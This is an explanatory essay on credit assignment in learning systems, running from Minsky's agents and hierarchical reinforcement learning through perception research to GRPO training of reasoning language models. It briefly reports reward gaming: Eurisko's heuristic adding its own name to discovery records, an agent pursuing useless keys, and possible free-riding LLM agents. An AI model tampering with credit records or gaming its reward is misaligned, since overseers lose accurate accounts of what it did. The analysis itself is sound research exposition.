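Minsky returned to credit assignment in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The book describes a mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he calls agents. In the section *Learning and Memory*, he doubts that any agent could determine which agents deserve credit, because high-level agents have almost no information about which low-level processes exist, and low-level agents have almost none about whether there are high-level goals. For example, the processes that move a person's legs do the same work whether the person is walking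 home or to the office.

A later section, *Local Responsibility*, illustrates this with a story about a business. Alice owns a wholesale store and asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells a salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles wins a large and profitable order, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver them. Minsky thinks Alice would be right to punish Bill, whose job included checking the stock. It is less clear whether Charles should be rewarded.

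A local scheme rewards an agent for doing what its supervisor asked, so Charles gets a reward. Charles gets nothing under a global scheme, which also requires that the agent's work helped achieve the top-level goal. Local reward is easy to build because each credit decision involves only one agent and its supervisor. Minsky's global scheme requires finding which agents connect to the original goal through an unbroken chain of completed subgoals, a search that an ordinary outcome reward doesn't involve.

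Minsky saw a trade-off between speed and responsibility. With local reward, many agents can improve at once, each at its own task. Learning is slower with global reward because agents often learn nothing from an experience. But Charles could eventually learn to check the stock himself instead of only obeying Bill. Minsky recommended the global scheme when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time. He expected a mind to use both schemes and to learn when each is appropriate.

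### The radio sale in numbers

Suppose Charles visits a customer half the time and phones the other half. He wins a radio order with probability 0.8 if he visits and 0.4 if he phones. The firm has radios in stock only 25% of the time, whatever Charles does, so the probability of a delivered order is 0.2 after a visit and 0.1 after a call.

The table uses the same log-odds update as the photograph example, with a learning rate of 1 and the average reward as the baseline. The last row shows how many episodes Charles needs to average out the noise, measured in the same way as for the hidden units.

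| | Local reward | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | A radio order | A delivered order |
| Average reward after a visit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average reward after a call | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average change in log-odds of visiting | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Episodes needed | 5 | 50 |

Charles needs ten times as much experience to learn the same selling skill from global reward, because most of his orders fail for reasons unrelated to him. If the firm never had any radios, the global reward would always be 0 and he would learn nothing from it. He would still learn to visit customers from local reward. That credit would be misplaced if only deliveries counted, but the skill would become useful as soon as the firm got radios.

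Suppose Charles can also check the stock and offer lamps when there are no radios. Lamps are always available and sell as well as radios. Checking raises his average chance of a delivered order from 0.15 to 0.6, but it lowers his chance of a radio order from 0.6 to 0.15. He therefore learns to check under global reward and not to check under local reward.

The firm can still do well with local reward if Bill learns to give better instructions. Alice pays Bill for deliveries, and telling Charles to sell lamps instead of radios raises Bill's average reward from 0.15 to 0.6. Once Bill has learned to do this, Charles's selling skill serves Alice's goal even if Charles knows nothing about that goal. This would not work if Alice also paid Bill for radio orders, or if Bill could not tell Charles to sell lamps.

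### Pushing blocks

A learner can credit an agent too generally, even when that agent did help reach the final goal. In *Local Responsibility*'s example of building a tower from blocks, pushing a block aside may make room for another, and the learner should remember that this helped. But if it concludes that pushing is useful in general, it will never finish another tower.

Suppose a block is in the way in 20% of situations. Pushing there raises the chance of finishing the tower from 0.1 to 0.7. In the other 80%, pushing knocks things over and lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.1. A learner that always pushes finishes 22% of its towers, and one that never pushes finishes 58%. If the learner stores a separate strength for each kind of situation, it can push only when a block is in the way and finish 70%.

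A learner with a single strength for pushing can do no better than 58%, however accurately it assigns credit. It would do even worse if it learned only from cluttered tables, because pushing helps there and it would then push everywhere.

### Managers that pay for obedience

Dayan and Hinton turned local reward into a working algorithm in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Their learner searches a maze for a goal using several levels of managers. The top manager covers the whole maze, and each level below divides the regions of the level above into quarters. Only the lowest level moves through the maze. Each manager above it can tell the level below to go north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search for the goal inside the current region.

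Dayan and Hinton call their main principle reward hiding. A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not the order helped the manager reach its own goal. If the sub-manager disobeys and happens to bring about the manager's goal, it gets no reward. Low-level managers can therefore become competent before the system has found the goal.

A second rule prevents misplaced credit by having a manager update its estimate of an order only if every level below obeyed. In the radio example, Charles might ignore Bill's order to sell radios and sell lamps instead. The delivery would then be no evidence of whether the order was a good idea, so Bill should learn nothing from it.

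In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal learner was slower at first than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values without a hierarchy, and wasted many moves that didn't carry out its managers' orders. Later it learned much faster, because a high-level manager could send it straight to a distant region. The same pattern appeared when the goal moved to a new place. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the difference means little.

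The feudal learner also learned moves that played no part in reaching the current goal, such as going east between two particular quarters. Training on the final goal alone would have done little to teach it these moves. They made exploration more efficient when the goal moved, but learning them took time because each sub-manager had to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including pointless ones. Dayan and Hinton therefore thought the method best suited to environments where the tasks change.

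*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applied the idea to several workers acting at the same time. Workers rewarded for achieving a manager's subgoals did substantially better than agents that shared one reward, and the method scaled better. The result depended on giving the manager an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. In the radio example, selling lamps would have to be one of them.

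### Subroutines with their own rewards

Dietterich notes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that feudal learning was designed for a specific kind of problem and does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. His method, MAXQ, treats a task as a computer program whose subroutines call one another. The programmer specifies the subtasks and when each one ends, and the system learns how to carry them out.

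The main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that must fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four places. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. "Get" and "Put" are separate subtasks, and both call a third subtask that drives to a given location. From one starting position, fetching the passenger takes 2 actions and delivering them takes 8, so the value of the whole trip is −2 + (20 − 8) = 10. MAXQ stores the −2 and the 12 separately.

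This division means each subtask can be learned using only the information that affects it. The driving subtask, for example, can leave out whether the passenger is on board. With these simplifications, MAXQ needs 632 stored values for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning, and it learns much faster. Without them, MAXQ would need 14,000.

A subtask can also have a pseudo-reward, which scores the state it ends in. Dietterich usually set it to 0 for a good ending and a fixed penalty such as −100 for a bad one. The subtask uses this score to choose its own actions, but MAXQ excludes it from the values passed to the level above. Otherwise the system would learn to maximise a mixture of real rewards and the programmer's guesses about which endings are good.

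A system can get the best possible score on a subtask and still do worse on the whole task. In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. If both exits have a pseudo-reward of 0, the robot learns to use the nearer door. If it starts one move from the lower door and three from the upper, it takes the lower door and needs 7 moves in total instead of 5. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower corrects this, but the programmer then has to know how good each exit is before the system has learned it.

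A small mistake in defining a subtask can have much worse effects. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second room's subtask as complete if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions the doors are closer than the goal, so the robot leaves. It then returns to complete the first subtask, and the cycle repeats forever because the robot is rewarded for completing each subtask.

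Dietterich proved that MAXQ converges to a policy in which every subtask is optimal given how the subtasks below it behave, a property he calls recursive optimality. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to the best policy the hierarchy allows. In exchange, the system can learn a subtask once, regardless of what its result will be used for, and reuse it wherever it is needed.

Penalties must also go to the right level of the task hierarchy. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 points if it runs out of fuel. The driving subtask does not keep track of fuel, so the penalty seems to come at random after good moves. He calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. His solution is for the programmer to split the reward by hand, so that the driving subtask receives the penalty for each move and the top level, which decides when to refuel, receives the penalty for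 an empty tank. This is the same judgement as punishing Bill for the missing radios. Dietterich found such splits easy to make in the problems he studied, but left finding them automatically to later research.

### Rules that pay one another

Holland's classifier systems assign credit through a payment scheme called the bucket brigade. Rules bid against each other to act, and the winner's bid goes to the rules that activated it, so no manager has to decide how much credit each rule gets.

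Suppose one rule examines the eyes in a photograph and passes on what it finds, and a second rule uses this to name the person. Each rule bids 10% of its wealth, and a correct name earns 10 units. If the name is always correct, the naming rule's wealth settles at 100, where it pays out 10 units per episode and takes in 10. The eye rule receives those 10 units, so its wealth also settles at 100. The money takes time to reach the eye rule, because the naming rule can't pay much until its own wealth has grown.

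A third rule now adjusts the contrast and posts a message at the same time as the eye rule. Either message can trigger the naming rule, which splits its payment between the senders. Each sender receives 5 units, and its wealth settles at 50. The contrast rule is a free rider because it earns as much as the eye rule, even though the names would be just as accurate without it. It also halves the eye rule's wealth, which could make the eye rule lose a later auction.

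Backpropagation avoids this fault because it measures each part's influence. *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls it essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Holland's rules either fired or did not, so their influence could not be calculated from small changes.

Eric Baum tried to fix the market with stricter property rights. In his Hayek Machine, only one agent at a time owns the right to act. The highest bidder buys that right from the current owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives, and then sells the right in the next auction. An agent can therefore no longer collect a payment just by being active at the right moment, and it profits only if it leaves the situation worth more than it paid.

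In the original photograph example, the right to act is worth 0.5 before anyone has looked at the eyes and 0.9 afterwards. An agent that buys it for 0.5, looks at the eyes and sells it for 0.9 makes a profit of 0.4, which is what looking contributes compared with not looking. An agent that then adjusts the contrast buys at 0.9 and sells at 0.9, so it earns nothing, but it goes bankrupt only if each action carries a small charge.

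This works only if prices are accurate. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum says that the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using an agent, and that a new agent can enter only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors. Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that the Hayek Machine solved more complex block-stacking problems than any earlier learning algorithm. It learned to solve arbitrary problems of this kind efficiently when it also received intermediate rewards and simple features, so property rights alone do not explain its success.

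The approach has recently returned with language models in place of hand-written rules. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), every agent uses the same language model but has its own prompt, bid and wealth. The model's weights stay fixed, so credit affects only which agents act and survive. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes applications in mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design. Free riders may be a problem for such a market, because an agent that writes fluent but useless intermediate text could be hard to recognise from its output.

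### The heuristic that signed other heuristics' work

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for useful concepts and for heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide the search. It gave each heuristic a numerical worth and raised that number when the heuristic helped produce something valuable. Eurisko could also write new heuristics and modify its own code.

One of these new heuristics quickly reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see why at first, but he eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

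The contrast rule in the bucket brigade receives credit because the scheme for assigning credit is crude, but the rule does not change the scheme. Lenat's heuristic altered the record that Eurisko used to assign credit. A more accurate formula for dividing credit would not have helped, because it would still have used a false list of contributors. To fix the problem, Lenat added a small layer of protected code that the heuristics could not modify.

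### A pilot and a gunner

A system with several skills can also give each one its own score. Suppose a pilot and a gunner crew the same ship. Each chooses between two techniques, a better one that succeeds 70% of the time and a worse one that succeeds 30% of the time. The pilot succeeds by avoiding enemy fire, and the gunner by hitting the target. Each success is worth one point, and both start out choosing at random.

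If the pilot and gunner share the total score, the gunner's results add noise to the pilot's updates, just as other units added noise to a hidden unit's updates. By the same measure as in the radio example, the pilot needs about 5 episodes with a separate score and about 12 with a shared one. If ten crew members had similar jobs and shared one total, each would need about 62 episodes.

This matters more to an animal than to a computer program. A program can lose a game thousands of times and keep learning, but an animal that takes too long to learn to avoid a predator may be killed. An animal therefore benefits if its brain uses separate signals where it can.

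Separate scores help only if the skills are independent. Suppose a violent turn raises the chance of avoiding fire from 0.3 to 0.7 but spoils the gunner's aim, lowering the chance of a hit from 0.7 to 0.2. The turn raises the pilot's score by 0.4 but lowers the ship's total score by 0.1. The pilot therefore learns to make the turn if scored separately, but would learn to avoid it under a shared score.

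Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for a separate signal. A young zebra finch learns to sing by listening to itself and adjusting its song, without food as a reward. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played a distorting sound over one syllable while finches sang. Dopamine neurons that signal to Area X, a region involved in song learning, became less active after a distorted syllable and more active when the usual distortion didn't occur. The signal to this region therefore depended on how the song compared with what the bird expected to hear.

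Area X also receives signals from another region about how far the bird has got in its song. These would let the bird learn that a sound is right at one point and wrong at another, the kind of distinction the block-pushing learner needed to make. The birdsong results do not show that mammals divide credit among their skills in the same way. The argument about noise does not depend on how the brain is wired, but proposals about which mammalian brain structures carry which signals are much more speculative, and some early ones contained serious errors.

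*Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2010) showed how separate modules can estimate their own shares of the reward when only one overall reward is available. Each module has access to the sum of the other active modules' estimates. In one test, a simulated person on a pavement had to pick up litter, avoid obstacles and stay on the path, with a module for each goal.

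A simple version of the idea has two modules, one that earns 4 points per episode and one that earns nothing. Each module keeps an estimate of its own contribution, starting at 0. After each episode, it moves its estimate halfway towards the total reward minus the other module's estimate. After one episode together, both estimates are 2. They add up to the correct total, so learning stops, and the module that earns nothing keeps half the credit.

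If the idle module then runs alone, the total is 0 and its estimate falls to 1. As long as the system keeps mixing episodes like this with joint ones, the estimates approach 4 and 0. Rothkopf and Ballard also found that varied combinations of tasks helped their modules learn, although researchers usually treat such variety as a complication. Their method assumes that the rewards from different goals add up, which would not be true of the pilot and gunner if sharp turns spoiled the gunner's aim.

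### Keys that open nothing

A learner can come to pursue a subgoal without being rewarded for it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened but none for picking up keys.

During training, the mazes contained twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

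The training had credited the right operation. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, every key can open a chest, so picking one up contributes a full reward. The agent learned with PPO, which also predicts future reward, so picking up a key can receive credit immediately. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, a sixth key contributes nothing. The agent could see how many keys it held and how many chests were left, but that comparison had never mattered in training. Like the learner that practised only on cluttered tables, the agent applied a useful operation where it no longer helped.

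Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because they are a more frequent sign of progress than opened chests. They inferred this goal from the agent's behaviour, and they accept that other goals might explain it. Time pressure would have done little to discourage detours for keys, because with their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of the next chest by only 2%.

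Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) to find out how much contrary experience an agent needs. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler game, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese and ignore a dish that usually lay beside it, 1% was enough.

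Rare counterexamples have little effect because they barely change the average reward. A habit that loses half the available reward in 1% of mazes lowers the average by only 0.5% of what is available, and training may stop improving before it removes such a small loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the same rule for dividing credit but concentrating training on mazes with high regret, where the agent earned much less than the best policy would have. When those mazes make up more of the training, dropping the habit raises the average reward by more.

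This usually worked, with an exception in the keys-and-chests game. The training program has to estimate the best possible score in each maze, and one version used the agent's highest score there so far. An agent that wastes time on keys rarely scores high when chests are scarce, so its regret looked small and the program did not select those mazes more often. The most flexible form of the method, which also edits mazes to create new ones, then did worse than ordinary training. When a separate algorithm calculated the true best score, the same method prevented the habit even when only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. Few tasks outside such games have a best score that can be calculated.

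## Rewarding a perceptual system for what it reports

Giving a subsystem its own score works only if the subsystem can't raise that score just by changing what it reports. Perception is especially prone to this problem because many rewards depend on what a learner believes it sees.

### Two rewards for recognising a face

Suppose the photograph system only has to report whether a picture shows a friend or a stranger. In one scheme, someone who knows the answer checks each report and gives a reward of 1 if it is right. In the other, the system generates its own reward of 1 whenever it concludes that a friend is present, because seeing a friend is pleasant.

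| In the picture | Report | Reward from an outside check | Self-generated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 1 | 1 |
| Friend | Stranger | 0 | 0 |
| Stranger | Friend | 0 | 1 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards are the same for pictures of friends but differ for pictures of strangers. If the system mistakes a stranger for a friend 10% of the time, then with the outside check, the policy-gradient formula changes the log-odds of that mistake by an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.09 per stranger. With the self-generated reward, the change is +0.09, so the mistake becomes more common. If a fifth of the pictures show friends, the system can end up reporting a friend in every picture, which earns the maximum self-generated reward with an accuracy of 20%.

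As with the captions, the false report did produce the reward, so the credit is not misplaced. But the reward trains a part of the system that it should not.

The same reward could usefully train a different part of the system, such as the one that decides where to go. Suppose 80% of the people in a café are friends, compared with 20% at a station. With accurate perception, choosing the café over the station contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the average reward. If the system mistakes half of all strangers for friends, the average rewards become 0.9 and 0.6, and the contribution falls to 0.3. If it mistakes every stranger for a friend, the contribution is 0, and the reward no longer trains the system to prefer the café.

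### The wishful-thinking argument

In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain avoids this problem by not training low-level sensory processing directly on reward. As he restated the argument later in the discussion, if reward depends partly on what the brain's learned model of the world reports, and learning changes that model in whatever way raises reward, then the model's reports will drift towards whatever is rewarding. Since people mostly see what is in front of them, at least one of these two assumptions must be false, and Byrnes rejects the second.

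His original example was a person who enjoys ocean views and comes to see every scene as an ocean. He later withdrew the example because he thinks pleasure in a view comes partly from simple, innate calculations in the brainstem. Learning in the cortex can't alter those calculations, so the first premise fails for that part of the pleasure.

He replaced it with a person opening their own report card. A row of A+ grades is rewarding, but the brainstem can't read English, so the reward has to depend on how the cortex interprets the card. If reward also trained the parts of the cortex that read the card, they would learn to see an A+ whatever grades were on it.

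Byrnes proposes that sensory areas learn by predicting their input, not from reward. Someone who expects an A+ and gets a C then has a prediction error, no matter how much they wanted the A+. As in the earlier rain example, the error also shows what the right answer was, which a reward does not.

Some experiments appear to contradict Byrnes because they found reward-related signals in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process most visual input. In one, macaques looked at dots whose colour indicated how much reward they would get. Byrnes thinks the signals arose because the monkeys paid closer attention to the more valuable dots. The neurons most affected by value were also strongly affected by attention, and both effects appeared at similar times.

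Other studies involve acetylcholine, a chemical that brain cells release after both rewards and punishments. Because it rises in both cases, it can't determine which of a sensory area's reports to strengthen, but it could make the area learn faster. Faster learning would also fit Seitz and Watanabe's finding that success at one task can make people better at detecting an irrelevant motion, which is different from seeing motion that isn't there. Byrnes calls his reading of these studies quick and dirty, and says he no longer stands by everything in the essay.

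### Whether later failure would correct false sightings

One commenter objected that artificial networks learn to see well when a single signal trains every layer. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, learned useful visual features from the errors in its final answers. DeepMind's Atari agent, which had a similar design, also worked with a signal based on the game score. Byrnes replied that the score comes from the game program, so the agent can't raise it by misreading the screen. These systems satisfy his second premise but not his first.

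The commenter answered that an internal reward would work too, because a reward for an A+ would improve the network's ability to understand report cards. That is right if something outside the network determines whether the reward arrives. But if the reward depends on the network's own reading, misreading a C as an A+ brings the same reward as reading an A+ correctly. The two disagreed less about the brain itself, since the commenter agreed that areas near the senses benefit most directly from predictive learning and areas near the output from reward.

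Another objection is that false beliefs lead to failures, which reward learning can then correct. An Atari agent that wrongly believes the path is clear will fall into a snake pit. Byrnes accepts that this correction works in a game, where the agent starts again with better settings, but says it doesn't work for an animal that dies.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about lions in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex reinforced by pleasure would learn not to recognise lions. Several readers replied that being eaten is much worse than seeing a lion, so a learner that maximises total reward should still learn to recognise them.

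An invented example shows when this reply works. Suppose an animal loses 1 point when it sees a lion and runs away. When it fails to see the lion, it loses nothing 95% of the time and 100 points the other 5%, when the lion attacks. Failing to see a lion loses it 5 points on average, so the total reward favours seeing lions. But an animal that misses ten lions in a row has a 60% chance of not being attacked, and each miss without an attack turns out better than running away would have. If an attack is always fatal, the animal never learns from the 100-point loss, and all the outcomes it does learn from favour not seeing lions.

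Evolution could still correct the fault over many generations by favouring animals whose sensory areas learn in some other way. That would support Byrnes's conclusion about how those areas learn within one lifetime.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander gives the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green upward arrow feels good and a red downward arrow feels bad, and misreading them is never punished later. The investor still doesn't start to see red arrows as green.

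This is a good counterexample to the idea that each kind of mistake needs its own punishment. As Alexander acknowledges, it is weaker against the idea that reward trains vision as a whole. The parts of the visual system that process the arrow also process traffic lights and road signs, so a change that reversed the arrow's perceived direction might cause serious mistakes elsewhere. Shared parameters can preserve a useless habit, but in this case they could keep perception of the arrow accurate.

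### Choosing where to look

Perception also involves actions, and reward can train those without changing how the brain interprets what it sees. Alexander's example is a yellowish blob at the edge of vision that might be a lion. Turning to look is a choice, and it may lead to an unpleasant discovery. He compares this choice to that of people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and avoid opening their budgeting program. They can learn not to check, even though they can't make themselves see an unpaid bill as paid.

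One of Alexander's readers suggested that evolution solved this by making a possible lion more frightening than a visible one. Suppose a visible lion is worth −3, an empty field is worth 0, and each is equally likely. An accurate estimate for the uncertain situation is −1.5, so seeing a lion produces a temporal-difference error of −1.5. If fear lowers the estimate to −5, looking produces an error of +2 when there is a lion and +5 when there isn't. Looking is then always a relief, but until it looks, the animal worries more than the danger warrants.

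Byrnes suggests another solution, which is an exception to his own rule. The inferior temporal cortex, the object area in the face-sorting experiment with macaques, connects to the brain's reward-learning circuits more fully than most sensory areas. Byrnes thinks this area helps choose which object to attend to and gets its own reward signal when it finds something frightening or exciting. Spotting a half-hidden lion would then strengthen the choice to attend to it, while a different signal would discourage the plan that led to the lion. Giving a pilot and a gunner separate scores follows the same principle.

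The proposal fits evidence that a connected part of the striatum receives more dopamine after unpleasant events, when most dopamine signals fall. It is still speculative, and Byrnes has since said that much of the anatomy in his early account was wrong. A reward for noticing threats could create false alarms if the same area both reported a threat and determined whether it was real. In Byrnes's proposal, a different part of the brain determines whether the object is dangerous, which avoids this problem.

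### Faces, scenes and a bet

Psychologists have long debated whether people see what they want to see or only say that they do. In 2019 Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 30 people while they judged images that blended a face with a scene. Participants earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. In just over half of the images, the scene made up between 45% and 55% of the mixture.

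Before each image appeared, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on whether it would contain more face or more scene. The participant gained 40 cents if the teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. With an opponent, the gains and losses reversed. The bets were right exactly half the time, so they gave no useful information. The 40 cents depended on the image, not on the participant's answer, so a biased answer could not win the bet and would tend to lose the 10 cents.

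Participants still tended to report the answer they wanted to be true. They reported "scene" more often when a teammate had bet on it and less often when an opponent had. The opponent trials show that participants were not just repeating the word they had last read. The two effects were 0.33 and 0.47 in log-odds, or about 8 and 12 percentage points for an evenly balanced image. People with a stronger bias earned less. The behavioural results replicated in a second group of 28 people.

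Leong and colleagues used a drift diffusion model to separate bias in seeing from bias in answering. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves towards one of two thresholds, one per answer. If the total starts closer to the "face" threshold, the person needs less evidence to give that answer, which is a bias in answering. If evidence for a face builds up faster than the image warrants, they interpret this as a bias in seeing. The two biases affect the spread of response times differently, so they could compare four versions of the model.

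| What the motive changes | Model score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,735 |
| Starting point only | 12,619 |
| Rate of evidence only | 12,546 |
| Both | 12,535 |

The best version included both biases, but the bias in the rate of evidence accounted for most of the improvement. A faster rate does not prove that perception changed, because a preference for one answer could also grow while the person decides. Leong and colleagues therefore trained a program to distinguish clear faces from clear scenes using activity in visual areas of the brain, then applied it to activity recorded while people viewed the blended images. The program's estimates shifted towards the category the person wanted to see, and the size of this shift was related to the bias in the rate of evidence but not to the bias in the starting point. The starting-point bias was related to activity in the nucleus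 accumbens, a region involved in motivation.

These results show that a motive can influence visual processing, but they don't show that reward trained that processing. The desired category changed from trial to trial, so the experiment measured a temporary effect. Brain areas that control attention were also more active when people gave the answer they wanted. This is consistent with Byrnes's account, in which reward can direct attention and attention can change activity in visual areas.

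### Looking, answering and seeing

The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through different brain systems. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) disagree in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, arguing that motivation changes where people look and how they answer, and that these changes explain the apparent effects on perception.

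In one experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. A correct answer paid 10 cents if it named one of the dots (the first, for example) and 1 cent if it named the other. People's answers shifted strongly towards the dot that paid more, with a bias of 1.75, but the speed of their eye movements showed almost no bias (0.04). Eye speed had closely matched people's answers before the payments began, so the money seems to have changed their answers and not their perception of speed.

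This is weaker evidence against Leong's result than it may appear, because the payments rewarded biased answers. If a person thinks there is a 20% chance that the 10-cent dot was faster, choosing it is worth 2 cents on average and choosing the other is worth 0.8 cents. Choosing the 10-cent dot pays more on average unless the person is more than about 91% sure that the other dot was faster. Biased answers had no such advantage in Leong's experiment.

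The evidence about gaze is a more direct challenge because it came from similar blends of faces and houses. Wolf and colleagues found that people tended to look towards the eyes of the face shortly before the face became dominant. People also looked at different places depending on which image they were asked to see, even though the instructions didn't mention eye movements. In another experiment, 24 people fixated on a chosen point. The blend looked evenly balanced to them when it was 43% face if they looked between the eyes, and 49% face if they looked at a prominent part of the house.

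Leong's participants saw each image for up to four seconds, so they may have looked at different parts depending on what they hoped to see. Wolf and colleagues did not repeat the betting task while recording gaze, so this remains a possible explanation. If so, reward affected where participants looked, an action that selects visual input, as when someone avoids looking at a bill.

### Paying people for what they see

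An earlier experiment came closer to the self-generated reward in the photograph example, because the payment depended on what people saw. Wilbertz, van Slooten and Sterzer (2014), in *Reinforcement of perceptual inference*, showed a red pattern to one eye and a blue pattern to the other. People then usually see one pattern for a few seconds, then the other. To work out which colour a person was seeing without asking, the researchers added faint targets to each pattern in turn. A target was visible only while the person was seeing the pattern it was on, so the researchers could infer the colour from the targets the person found.

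While one colour was visible, 37 participants had a 50% chance of gaining 10 cents every two seconds, and another 34 had the same chance of losing 10 cents. Compared with the other colour and with the period before the gains and losses began, people saw the rewarded colour for longer and the punished colour for less time. Both effects were modest, at 0.36 and 0.47 standard deviations. In the punishment group, most of the change came from seeing the unpunished colour for longer. If the gains and losses had only made a colour more noticeable, people should have seen the punished colour for longer too.

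About two thirds of participants correctly guessed which colour had affected their money, so some may have known what was happening. Wilbertz and colleagues still found the effects after excluding everyone who might have used a deliberate strategy, but they could not rule out an unconscious bias in how people responded to the targets. The effects were no longer detectable once the payments stopped, which suggests that any learning was short-lived.

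Both patterns were present, so neither percept was a mistake. The experiment suggests that reward can influence which of two displayed images a person sees, but it did not test whether reward can make someone see a friend in a picture of a stranger.

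## Reasoning steps in language models trained on the final answer

When a language model reasons in writing, researchers can delete or replace some of the text and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a person looking at a picture. Many of these models learn mainly from a reward for the final answer, so their reasoning is a good place to look for idle operations.

### Training on checkable answers

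A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything written so far. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a passage of working that can run to thousands of tokens, before it answers.

Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code against tests. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the program does not check the reasoning.

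*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used training method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The older method, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the reward from each point in the text. That takes a lot of memory, and accurate predictions are hard to learn when only the last token gets a reward. GRPO does without the second model. The language model answers the same question several times (64 in the original experiments), and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of an answer is

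(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and every token in the answer gets that same advantage.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 15% of 80?" four times, and two of its answers are right. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage of every token | Advantage divided by length |
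|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 50 | 1 | +1 | +0.02 |
| Correct working plus a remark on the history of percentages | 200 | 1 | +1 | +0.005 |
| An early slip | 50 | 0 | −1 | −0.02 |
| A correct start, then a slip | 200 | 0 | −1 | −0.005 |

The history remark in the second answer gets the same advantage as the working that produced the right number, and the correct opening steps in the fourth get the same negative advantage as the slip. PPO's second model could in principle avoid both errors. If its predicted chance of a right answer stayed the same throughout the history remark, the remark would produce a temporal-difference error of 0. GRPO relies on averaging, so the remark's credit cancels only if the remark is as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

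### A bias towards long wrong answers

The last column of the table shows a further step in GRPO's original formula, which divides each answer's total update by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. In the example, the penalty per token is a quarter as large for the long wrong answer as for the short one.

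Reasoning often gets longer during training. It did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by GRPO alone, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work. The bias could explain part of the increase in length even if the model learned no such skill.

To test this, the paper removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With eight answers, for example, the original formula multiplies each reward's difference from the average by about 3 when one answer is right, and by 2 when four are right. A small model trained with the original formula kept writing longer answers after its reward had nearly stopped improving. With the corrected formula, the length levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter. Answers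 grew at first under both formulas, so the bias does not account for all of the growth.

Five popular open-source versions of PPO had the same fault, which predates GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces much of the effect to wrong answers, because a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers. The bias also affects newer models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when training averaged over each answer's length, a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones.

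Correcting the formula keeps the penalty on each token from shrinking as an answer gets longer. It still doesn't distinguish useful tokens from those that didn't contribute, because all tokens in an answer get the same advantage.

### Vestigial reasoning

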